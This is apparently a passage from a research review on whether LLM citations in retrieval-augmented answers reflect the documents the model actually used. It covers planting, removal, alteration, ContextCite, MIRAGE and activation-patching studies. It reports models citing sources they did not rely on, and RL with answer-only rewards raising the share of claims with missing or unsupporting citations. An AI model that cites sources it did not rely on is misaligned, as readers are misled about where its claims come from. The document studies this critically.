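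### Why the rates are so different

On Natural Questions, planting words in a relevant but uncited document drew a citation 57% of the time in one study and 14% in the other. The studies differed in at least six ways:

| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Command R+ (104 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion) |
| When the model adds citations | After an uncited draft | As it writes the answer |
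| Citations per statement | Any number, about three on average | Exactly one |
| Planted words | The words that the citation covered | Four words chosen by length |
| Planted document | One that the model had judged relevant | Any uncited passage from the search |
| Cases counted | Only those where the words reappeared | All |

The effect of the last difference can be estimated from the published counts. Without the filter, Wallat and colleagues' rate falls from 57% to 39%. Khan and Bhuyan rejected the filter because it does not isolate the effect of planting. Even with nothing planted, the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers, because the model had written them the first time. If about the same share reappeared after planting, applying the filter to Khan and Bhuyan's data would raise their rate from 14% to at most 23%. Filtering therefore explains part of the gap, but far from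 all of it.

How citations are scored seems to matter less. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation to the planted passage anywhere in the answer, their rate on Natural Questions rose only from 14.0% to 17.8%.

The number of citations allowed may matter more. Command R+ could add the planted document to its original citations, as it did with Carl Weathers, whereas Qwen2.5-7B had to replace its only citation. Adding a source is a smaller change than replacing the only one, so it could plausibly happen more often. It also harms readers less, because they still have the good sources, although someone counting sources would overestimate the claim's support.

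The results for random documents fit this explanation. The two studies nearly agree there, with 12% for Command R+ and 11% for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions. If Command R+ were simply much more prone to matching words, its rate should have been higher for random documents too, but the large gap appears only when the document is about the right subject. A model that may cite several sources might reasonably add a page about *Rocky* that now contains the name Carl Weathers. The agreement on random documents could still be a coincidence, with several differences canceling each other out.

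No experiment has isolated the effect of the model, the draft or the limit on the number of citations. Researchers could start by running Qwen2.5-7B with a prompt that allows several citations, which would change the limit but keep the model and the draft the same.

### Training on correct answers

Many search agents are trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer, citing the wrong passage doesn't lower the score.

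Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B in this way: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search. All three shared a starting point with the untrained model, which made it possible to compare their rates directly. The table gives the attributable rates for relevant but uncited passages:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
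|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did better than the original model on some datasets and worse on others, and none of the differences was statistically significant. R-Search did worse on all four datasets, but only its increase on RAGTruth, from 2.9% to 5.9%, was significant (3.0 points, with an interval of 1.2 to 4.8). The increase was not significant when the researchers planted words in random passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer, so the evidence that R-Search's training made its citations worse is fairly weak.

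Khan and Bhuyan's data do not fully support their conclusion that rewarding correct answers does nothing for citation faithfulness. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, which on Natural Questions is half of the original model's rate of unfaithful citations. For Search-R1 on that dataset, the interval for the change runs from a drop of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2, so a substantial improvement remains possible. On RAGTruth, a 7-point improvement was impossible because the original rate was only 2.9%.

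Khan and Bhuyan also gave the agents five fixed passages so that every model had the same evidence, although the agents had learned to run their own searches. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of Natural Questions items and 52% of QAMPARI items, compared with 30% and 37% for the original model. It may have skipped the questions that were hardest to cite correctly. The comparison also cannot separate reinforcement learning from other effects of extra training, because it includes no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning.

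With live search, answer-only rewards appear to do more damage. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained agents from Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions by searching guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts. They first trained the model on example searches whose claims matched the evidence, and then applied reinforcement learning with different rewards. They measured the share of claims that had no citation or whose cited evidence did not support them:

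| Model | Correct answers | Claims with a missing or unsupporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| After training on examples | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| After rewards for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| After rewards that also required support | 75.1% | 4.7% |

In the last version, a correct answer earned credit only if an automatic checker found that every claim cited evidence that supported it. The agent was slightly more accurate than the one trained on correct answers alone, so better citations did not reduce accuracy here.

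These results are compatible with Khan and Bhuyan's because the two studies measured different things. A citation can be sensitive to planted words and still support its claim. Chen and colleagues also counted missing citations as failures, so part of the rise to 31.8% may come from an agent that had stopped citing some claims. Khan and Bhuyan would have missed that change because they discarded any answer without exactly one citation per sentence.

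Chen and colleagues also replaced the evidence that the agents retrieved with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the agent whose reward required support, but by only 5 points for the one rewarded for correct answers alone, which apparently relied much more on parametric memory. This test evaluates answers as a whole, so it doesn't identify which citations were post-rationalized. Chen and colleagues note that their reward can enforce support but not causal use.

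### What a moved citation means

Wallat and colleagues treat a citation that moves to a planted document as a sign of post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan adopt that interpretation but acknowledge that it is open to question. In the Heath Ledger example, the model may have taken the name from passage 1 both times and picked the citation number by matching words. The original citation would then be faithful and only the new one unfaithful. Or the answer may have come from the model's training, in which case both citations are post-rationalized. The output is the same in both cases, so a moved citation shows that the model's choice of citation was sensitive to wording, but doesn't show whether the model used the source it cited first.

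The test can also miss post-rationalized citations, since a model that answers "Heath Ledger" from memory may keep citing passage 1 after the planting. The rates in these studies therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on how common post-rationalization is. A removal test, which takes away the cited document, checks more directly whether the model used it.

Some of the citations may have moved because the model was following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan told it to answer only from the numbered passages, and the planting put some of the answer's words in passage 4. They accept that citing that passage could count as obeying the prompt, but they did not check any flagged cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. It is fairly plausible for the Ledger example, because the altered passage mentions the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", so a reader could guess the missing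 word. It is much less plausible for the passage about Nixon's speech, from which nobody could infer that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed. Checking whether each altered passage supports the claim would separate the two kinds of case.

The rates also don't measure how often matching words mislead a model in ordinary use, because both studies created the misleading match themselves. Real search results often share words with an answer without supporting it, since word-based search favors passages that share words with the question. But passages containing four consecutive words of the answer may be uncommon. Neither study measured how often they turn up, so a 14% success rate for planted words can't be converted into a share of everyday citations.

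There appears to be no published planting test on a frontier model from 2026. Command R+ and Qwen2.5-7B both date from 2024, and the three search agents are based on Qwen2.5-7B. Van Dort and Heuss published newer work in June 2026, but they studied the internals of Llama-3.1-8B, another small model from 2024. A better model might respond more to meaning and less to the planted words, but these studies can't show whether it would, because the only large model tested also used a different citation format.

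Testing the newest models would not be difficult. The planting test only requires editing the documents and reading the answer, so it also works on models whose internals are private. Khan and Bhuyan ran their whole study on free cloud computing. For a commercial model, researchers would need to repeat the unaltered question several times, because the same input might not always give the same citations.

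## How can one test whether a document shaped a claim?

To find out whether a document shaped a claim, researchers have to change the documents and see whether the claim changes. They can withhold every document, remove one, or alter the fact in question. The planting test also changes a document, but it checks whether the citation moves. With access to the model's internal computation, researchers can also trace which words of the input affected which words of the answer.

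### Asking without the documents

The simplest test is to ask the question again without any documents. If the model still answers "Berlin", it can produce the fact from parametric memory, but it may still have taken the answer from a document the first time.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) show that this test can mislead. They collected answers from Qwen2.5-7B that contained a number, often a year, that also appeared in the documents. Without any documents, the model could still produce the number for 220 of 425 claims. They then replaced the number in the documents with a false one and asked again. For 191 of those 220 claims (87%), the model followed the documents and gave the false number, even though it could produce the correct one from memory.

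For the other 205 claims, the model could not produce the number without documents. But in six of these cases, it still gave the original number after the researchers changed it in the documents. The rest of the text may have given it enough clues to recall the number. So when a model fails the no-document test, we can conclude that the documents helped, but not that the model copied the fact from them.

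### Removing one document

In a removal test, researchers take out one document and leave the others in place. They can let the model write a new answer, or keep the original answer and calculate how probable each word would have been without the document. The second method gives a score for each document:

influence = log p(claim | all documents) − log p(claim | all documents except this one)

Scoring existing text is faster than generating a new answer. It also picks up changes in probability that are too small to alter the answer.

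*The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this removal score with measures of similarity. All of them could distinguish documents that contained an answer from documents on unrelated subjects. When the documents without an answer were on the same subject, the similarity measures did no better than chance, while the removal score's performance barely changed. The removal score is therefore a much better guide than shared words or a shared topic. However, the comparison tests whether the score identifies documents that contain an answer, which is not quite the same as identifying documents the model used.

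Any deletion can disturb an answer, so a removal test needs a control. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) compared deleting the correct answer from the input with deleting other text of the same length. The models' scores fell by 37 to 65 points without the answer and by at most 13 without the other text. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) also paired its edits with matched sham edits. The real edits had effects beyond those of the sham edits, but these effects differed among the four models tested. A removal result for one model may therefore not apply to another, even when both read the same documents.

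Removal is harder to interpret when an agent searches in several steps. A document may contribute nothing directly to the final sentence but lead the agent to search for the document that does. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tested this by deleting one document from an agent's run and replaying everything after that point. Across 23,322 deletions, the effect on the run had almost no correlation (−0.026) with a static measure of the document's usefulness. Removing a document only from the final input would miss this indirect influence.

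### A perfect citation audit

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, combined a removal test with a citation audit. Their system gave Qwen2.5-3B ten documents per question and let it cite up to two. The audit compared the titles of the cited documents with those that human annotators had marked as the evidence. The researchers then removed each document in turn, generated a new answer, and scored the change:

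influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the set of citations)

Both changes run from 0, for no difference, to 1, for no overlap at all.

One question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents that the annotators had marked. The removal test gave a very different picture:

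| | Above the influence threshold | Below it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 | 1 |
| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

Faizan and Alharthi suggest that the uncited documents, which included passages about other American filmmakers, made the model more likely to answer "American". Their results point to another explanation, because the influence scores of the ten documents averaged 0.97 out of a possible 1. Even if nine documents had scored 1, the lowest score could not have been much below 0.7. Removing the cited document with "weak" influence therefore also changed most of the output.

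The threshold was the median score for that question, so at least half of the documents would count as influential whatever the scores were. When removing almost any document changes almost every word, the model may be rewriting its answer after any edit. A control that deleted irrelevant text would show whether this was happening, but the paper doesn't report one.

In the full evaluation of 7,405 questions, the model answered 53.5% correctly, and its citations scored 71.6% for agreement with the annotators' choices. The paper reports an average influence of 0.0000 for this run only because the researchers switched off the removal test, which would have required about 11 model runs per question. The case of the two directors shows that a citation audit and a removal test can disagree, but there is no estimate of how often they do.

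Another weakness of the influence score is that it counts a reworded answer as changed, even if the meaning is the same. It also misses any shift in probability that leaves the wording intact, so a score of zero does not show that a document had no effect.

### Two reports with the same fact

Suppose that reports A and B both state that a bridge is closed, and a model writes that the bridge is closed. The following numbers are invented:

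| Reports in the input | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 |
| Only A | 0.94 |
| Only B | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Removing both reports lowers the probability by 0.65, but removing only A or only B lowers it by just 0.01. Testing the reports one at a time would therefore suggest that neither mattered.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by adding the documents one at a time. A document's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the probability, taken over every order in which the documents could be added. Here there are two orders:

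- If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.94, a gain of 0.64.
- If A comes second, it raises the probability from 0.94 to 0.95, a gain of 0.01.

The average is (0.64 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.325. B has the same value, and the two add up to the full 0.65.

Sharing the credit can leave every document with a low score, even when the claim depended on them as a group. If ten reports contained the fact, and any one of them was enough to raise the probability to 0.95, each would have a Shapley value of only 0.065. A system that ignored documents scoring below 0.1 would then ignore all ten.

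Exact Shapley values also require a result for every combination of documents, which is 1,024 for ten documents and about a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this is feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) greatly reduces the computation by having a language model score how well each source supports each key point of the answer, then dividing credit based on those scores. This handles overlapping sources, but it measures support rather than each source's effect on the model that wrote the answer.

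If "using" a report means that the model would not have made the claim without it, the model used neither report, but if it means that the report alone was enough to produce the claim, the model used both. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) measures these two properties separately, as necessity and sufficiency, and trains models to cite text that has both. In the bridge example, a citation to A alone would score almost zero for necessity but very high for sufficiency. A citation to both reports would score high on both measures.

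To find out whether a claim rests on the reporting, the most useful test is to remove all the reports that carry the same fact. If the claim's probability then falls sharply, the claim depended on that group. This standard is weaker than the definition by Wallat and colleagues, which requires the cited document itself to have affected the claim. The model might have taken the fact from B and cited A. Readers could not tell this from the numbers in the table, which describe what the model would do with different inputs, not how it produced this answer.

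### ContextCite

Testing every combination of documents soon becomes impossible, but a random sample of combinations can give a good approximation. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that works as follows:

1. Split the documents into sentences and choose a statement in the answer.
2. Create a reduced input by keeping or removing each sentence at random, with equal probability.
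3. Calculate the probability p that the model would write the original statement from this reduced input.
4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, but log-odds have no such limits, which makes them easier to fit with a linear formula.
5. Repeat this for a number of random inputs, often 32.
6. Fit the formula below to the results, and use each weight w as the influence score of its sentence.

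log-odds of the statement ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v is 1 if the sentence was in the input and 0 otherwise. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and so sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, which is also why 32 random inputs were enough in one example with 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the statement's probability fell. On three datasets, it matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients or similarity. ContextCite also predicts the effects of new random removals well. When Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) reran it with Llama 3 8B in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, the predicted and actual effects had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

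The linear formula assumes that the effects of sentences add up, which is not true when sentences repeat the same fact. Fitted to the four cases in the bridge example, without the LASSO penalty, it gives each report a weight of 1.90. This improves on removing one report at a time, because both reports now receive credit. But the formula predicts a probability of 0.50 with neither report and 0.87 with one, when the true figures are 0.30 and 0.94. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to have trouble when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest checking the fit on a few random removals that were not used to fit the formula.

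They also describe two problems with removing sentences. A deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text. If a sentence about Charlie is removed, "he" in the next sentence may now refer to John. The method can also understate a source's influence when one statement in the answer follows from another. Suppose an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age depends on the document that gives the birth year, but the birth year stays in the answer when that document is removed, so the document gets little credit for the age.

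*Tokengeist* (2026) addresses the second problem by tracing a statement to earlier text in a conversation and then tracing that text to its own sources. When ContextCite scored each step on Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of true sources found from 42% to 86%. Other successors mainly reduce the computation needed. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing each source, and TracLLM searches long inputs for the parts worth testing.

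None of these methods solves the problem of facts the model already knows. If the model can write a sentence from memory, removing the document changes little, whether or not the model used it. Trinh and colleagues trained three models on a set of cybersecurity documents, then tested four attribution methods on a mixture of those documents and others. After training, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downward. When the researchers used the scores to identify which documents a model had been trained on, all four methods performed at about chance.

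Poor separation counts against the methods, but it does not prove that they misjudged which source the model used. The labels show which documents were in the training set, and a model can still read and use a document it saw in training.

### Altering the fact

Changing a fact in the documents avoids part of this problem because the documents then disagree with the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues replaced a number in every document that contained it and asked the question again. They attributed the answer to the documents if it contained the false number and to memory if it contained the original one. They generally discarded answers that contained both numbers or neither.

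When the release date of the first iPhone was changed to 1967 in the passages, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the phone came out on June 29, 1967. When a date in passages about the film *Smokey and the Bandit* was changed to 1952, the model still wrote 1977 and cited three passages that no longer supported that year.

Among the Qwen2.5 models, the share of claims from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the one with 14 billion parameters. It was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, about the same share as for claims from the documents, so a citation did not indicate that the model had relied on the documents.

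The rate also depended on how far the researchers moved a date:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects an absurd date may have read the passage and judged it wrong. Abbas and colleagues accept that the test partly measures resistance to contradictory evidence. The smallest change is therefore the best guide to ordinary use, but even with that change, a model might take a fact from a true document and reject the false version.

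In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the false number and the true one, and added that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues made an exception to their rule and counted these answers as coming from the documents. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Such answers clearly draw on both the documents and memory, so neither label fits them well. More capable models may detect alterations more often, which would make the test harder to use on them.

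The alteration also has to be complete. At first, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Correcting this cut the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Because they changed the number everywhere, the test can show whether the fact came from the documents or from memory, but not which document supplied it.

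Abbas and colleagues also used these answers to test an automatic support checker, which could not distinguish between claims from memory and claims from the documents. They conclude that checking support cannot reveal where a claim came from. That is true for ordinary answers, where a post-rationalized citation may fully support the claim. In this experiment, however, the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory, so a good checker should have caught those claims. The result is better evidence that this checker missed wrong numbers.

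A related experiment shows why agreement between an answer and its evidence does not establish that the evidence shaped the answer. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models fill in a rubric, checklist or similar structure before giving a decision that followed from it by a fixed rule. They then edited the structure so that the correct decision changed. On three of the four tasks, the share of consistent cases fell by an average of 18 to 23 percentage points when the decision also had to match the edited structure. Some of the failures may have been errors in applying the rule, since giving the models a tool to calculate the decision removed much of the problem.

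### MIRAGE and the model's internals

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, a two-step method that traces individual words.

The first step finds the words in an answer that are sensitive to the documents. At each position, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word, once with the documents and once without them. The answer up to that point stays the same. MIRAGE measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

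shift = Σ p(word | with documents) × log [p(word | with documents) / p(word | without documents)]

In the version that needs no human labels, a word counts as sensitive if its shift is at least one standard deviation above the average for that example.

The second step traces each sensitive word to a document. MIRAGE compares the probability of the word in the answer with that of the word the model would have chosen without documents. It then uses gradients to calculate how much a tiny change to each document word would affect the gap between the two probabilities. MIRAGE cites the documents that contain the words with the largest effects, such as the top 5%.

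Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE on 1,144 examples in five languages. It agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, or 87% after calibration on 142 labeled examples. But the annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, so agreement with them does not show that MIRAGE identified which documents the model used.

One of Qi and colleagues' examples has the same problem. An answer about library alarms included the claim that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. The model cited a document which explains that a code can stop the siren after someone sets it off by accident. MIRAGE found no source for the claim, and Qi and colleagues treat this as correct because the document does not support it. But the model could still have written the claim because it misread the document, in which case MIRAGE missed the document's influence.

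The threshold can also cause errors. It is relative to the other words in the same example, so some words may pass even when the model wrote the whole answer from memory. The second step may cite several documents that repeat the same information, and its results depend on the choice of gradient method.

Later work suggests measuring the documents' influence at the disputed word. Abbas and colleagues tested ten measures on their altered-document data, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the documents scored 0.79 on average. Similar comparisons over the whole sentence scored about 0.7, and removing single passages scored about 0.6. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51. The labels came from the alteration test, so these scores measure how well each method predicts resistance to a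 false number, which may differ from what the model did with the original documents.

Even the best measure mainly detected whether the model could give the number from memory. It did much worse among claims the model could have made from memory, where a test is most needed. When the researchers used it to flag claims in their main dataset, more than half of the flags were wrong for each of the six models, however many claims they flagged.

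Other researchers look at the model's activations. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compare them with and without the documents, but state that their method cannot certify which source a particular answer used. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to detect whether an answer came from documents or from memory. When each source was sufficient on its own, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the documents. That is very close to the 87% of known facts for which Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered documents, though this could be a coincidence. The classifiers did worse when an unrelated document contained the answer, so they may have relied partly on matching words.

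### Running the tests in practice

A model that chooses its words partly at random may give different answers to the same input, so a claim that disappears when a researcher removes a document may have disappeared by chance. Running the model repeatedly with and without the document helps, but it can take many runs. If a claim appears in 80% of answers with the document and 60% without it, a researcher would need about 80 answers under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

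Calculating the probability of the original wording avoids this randomness, but that probability can fall even when the claim hasn't changed. Without the document, for example, the model might write "the bridge is shut" instead of "the bridge is closed". Letting the model write new answers solves this only if someone compares their meaning with that of the original. Abbas and colleagues avoided the problem by testing numbers, which limited them to answers that contained a suitable one. These made up about 70% of answers in their main dataset, but only 17% and 22% in the other two.

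The tests also differ in cost and in the access they require:

| Test | Extra model runs | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 1 | Control over the documents |
| Removing each document | 1 per document | Control over the documents; probabilities if the wording stays fixed |
| ContextCite | Usually 32 to 256 | Control over the documents and probabilities |
| Altering a fact | 1 per claim | Control over the documents |
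| MIRAGE | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass | The model's weights |

Long inputs make the differences larger. With 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, the model would process 9.9 million tokens if every document were removed in turn. ContextCite with 32 random inputs would need about 1.6 million, since each input contains about half of the text. ContextCite can reuse those runs for every statement in the answer.

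The companies behind many commercial models withhold the probabilities that ContextCite needs and the weights that MIRAGE needs. Researchers who supply the documents themselves can still alter or remove them and read the new answers. If a search product fetches its own pages, usually only the company that runs it can carry out these tests.

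## Why do models attach citations they did not rely on?

The alteration test by Abbas and colleagues showed that models usually cite the documents even for claims that come from memory. The test did not show what makes a model add the citation, or why it cites one document rather than another.

### Tracing the decision to cite

Van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that control whether it cites a document. They asked it each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant factual sentence of the same form. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The prompt told the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

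They then compared the two runs using activation patching. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the basic procedure, which here works as follows:

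1. Run the model with the relevant document and save its activations.
2. Run it with the irrelevant document, but overwrite the activations at one location with the saved ones.
3. Check how far the output moves toward that of the first run.
4. Repeat for other locations.

If the citation returns, the copied activations were sufficient to restore it. Copying in the other direction, from the irrelevant run into the relevant one, tests whether the model needs the activations at that location to cite.

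After the answer, the model can either open a bracket to begin a citation or end the sentence with a period. Van Dort and Heuss measured how strongly it preferred the bracket, then calculated how much of the difference between the two runs each patch restored:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

In a hypothetical example, if the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score is 3/6, or 0.5.

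The citation depended heavily on the word "Uganda" appearing in both the document and the question. A component early in the model added information to the first "Uganda", and that information then passed to the second. Patching the activations at the second "Uganda" was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that these activations mark the entity as one that the document mentions.

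That interpretation is reasonable, but the activations might contain more than a match. The question comes after the document, so by the time the model processes the second "Uganda", it may also have picked up "Kampala" from the document. Testing a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would help to separate these explanations. If the model still cited it, the matching name would probably be enough to produce a citation.

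The components also worked together. Disrupting just one in the middle of the model could remove more than 60% of the model's tendency to cite, but restoring just one typically brought back only 10% to 30%. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this pattern arises when an output requires several conditions at once. If citing requires both A and B, losing either one prevents it, but restoring A has no effect while B is missing.

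Command R+ may have cited relevant documents with planted words far more often than random ones partly because the relevant documents were more likely to mention the people or things in the question. But it also cited the altered passage about Nixon's speech, so a match with the answer can sometimes be enough for a citation.

### Are citing and answering separate?

If the model cited the document because it had taken "Kampala" from it, the activations at the answer word should strongly affect the citation. Van Dort and Heuss expected this but found that those activations were not among the most important influences. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite through a process that is partly separate from the one that produces the answer. The model could then recall "Kampala" from memory and still cite the document because "Uganda" matches.

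The evidence for this separation is weaker than the evidence for name matching. Activation patching only detects what differs between two runs, so if the model answered "Kampala" both times, it could miss any part of the citing process that responds to the answer itself. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that backup components can take over when researchers disrupt the usual ones, which makes the usual ones look less important than they are.

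The paper is also somewhat inconsistent about the answer word. It says that information from earlier components comes together there and that a correct answer is necessary for a citation. The answer may therefore affect the decision without being the main influence on it. Van Dort and Heuss did not map how the model produced its answers, so they could not measure how much the two processes overlap.

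They studied one small model and patched only examples that followed a single template. Their measure cannot distinguish a component that makes a citation more likely from one that makes the model less likely to end the sentence. Strengthening the components they identified restored more than 90% of missing citations in the simple setting, which is good evidence that those components affect citing. With several documents and harder questions, the same approach raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

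### When memory goes with correct citations

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) found that heavier reliance on memory went with better citations in two small Llama models, which wrote long reports from up to 15 documents. They compared the models' activations at the numbers of citations that supported their sentences with those at the numbers of citations that did not.

They focused on two kinds of component. Attention brings in information from earlier text, including the documents, while feed-forward layers are thought to hold much of the model's parametric memory. The researchers measured how much each feed-forward layer changed the activations, and called the size of this change parametric force:

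parametric force = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²)

Each v is the change to one of the d numbers that represent the token. Correct citations had higher parametric force in both models. Dassen and colleagues interpret this as the model's memory confirming the document's contents.

*FACTUM* gives a reason not to treat strong use of memory as a sign of a wrong citation, since a claim may draw on both memory and a document. But "correct" here only means that the cited document supports the claim, not that the model relied on it, so these citations could still be post-rationalized.

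High parametric force may not mean that the model is recalling the fact. It is measured at the citation number, after the model has written most or all of the claim. Feed-forward layers also have functions other than recall, and van Dort and Heuss found that these layers help produce the citation itself.

Dassen and colleagues also conclude that correct citations require close alignment with the source documents. But in the larger model, their measure of alignment was higher for correct citations with one classifier, lower with another and no different with the third. Their best detector scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. The results are correlations and leave much of the difference between right and wrong citations unexplained.

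### Memory can guide the search

Memory can also influence which documents reach the model. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) studied answers to commercial questions, mostly about US home internet. They asked GPT-5.4 nano, the model behind their ChatGPT tests, which brands and websites it would recommend without searching, then compared those recommendations with its searches and citations.

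When the model had recommended a brand from memory, it included that brand in its search queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. Websites it had named from memory for the same question received 47% of its citations, compared with 25% for websites it had named for a different question. The overlap was therefore not just due to a few websites being popular for every question.

A model that already favors a brand may therefore search for it, find a page about it and cite that page. The page supports the answer, but the model might have named the brand without it. Of the brands that ChatGPT introduced into its answers, 46% appeared on none of the cited pages. The comparison is observational, and well-known brands also have more pages to find, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

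A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence that memory can affect an answer even when the documents stay the same. Chen and Koudas gave the model descriptions of five products and told it that the brand names had been assigned at random. The same description reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. The facts in the description would pass a check for accuracy, but they could not explain the difference in ranking.

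### Order and layout

When two documents support the same claim, something other than support must determine which one the model cites. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether layout matters. They recorded GPT-5.4 as it searched the web, then selected 113 pairs of pages in which both pages appeared to support the same fact. They rewrote one page in each pair two ways, once in ordinary paragraphs and once with headings and lists. They then had the model answer again with each version, keeping the rest of its search results the same.

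The model cited the plain version an average of 2.7 times per answer, and the structured version about 0.5 more times (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84). It cited the competing page about as often in both cases. The share of answers that cited the structured version at all was 4.5 percentage points higher, but this difference is less certain because its interval (−1.4 to 10.4) includes zero.

In one example, two US State Department pages explained that some countries require a passport to remain valid for six months. The model cited one page in every run but cited the other only when that page had headings and lists.

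The two versions also differed in wording, so this comparison does not establish an effect of layout alone. Selvam and Ghosh therefore ran another test in which they changed only the layout, putting each sentence on its own line of a list. Across all the pairs, this made the model 6.7 points more likely to cite the page. But in a subset that they tested twice, the effect was −1.7 points the first time and −8.3 the second. Layout may matter for some pages, but this experiment did not find a consistent effect.

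The main experiment is more informative about how claims relate to citations. A later analysis found that answers stated the shared facts about equally often with either version of the page, but credited them to the altered page slightly more often when it was structured. A page's presentation can apparently change which source gets credit without changing the claim. However, the model may also have used the newly cited page more, so this result does not prove that the model ignored it.

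Some of the variation was random. When the researchers repeated 120 runs with identical inputs, 15% of the repeats differed from the original run in whether the model cited the page.

The evidence on whether document order affects citations is mixed. In the original searches, GPT-5.4 cited 85% of first-ranked pages and 43% of fifth-ranked pages, but search engines tend to put better pages first. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the order of the pages in each pair, moving a page up increased its chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points in the main experiment and had no average effect in a second set of pairs. Chen and Koudas rotated eight sources through every position. GPT-5.4 nano cited the same source 60% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite showed almost no difference.

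In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) found a much larger effect of order in 252,000 trials with six models. They gave each model two versions of a product review and recorded which one it cited first. Relevance to the question and position in the list had the largest effects, and formatting changes had little effect. Order may have mattered so much because the reviews were nearly identical and about 86% of answers cited only one of them. In *CITECHOICE*, GPT-5.4 typically cited six documents per answer, so a page could come second and still be cited.

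### Citations passed between agents

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In TrajectoryKit, an open-source example, the orchestrator cannot search the web or open full pages. It works from researchers' notes and page summaries and cites pages it has never read.

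A citation to a page that was never in the orchestrator's input can still be faithful if the page shaped the claim through the notes. But the orchestrator cannot check the notes against the page, and a removal test would have to start at an earlier stage, where the page was in the input.

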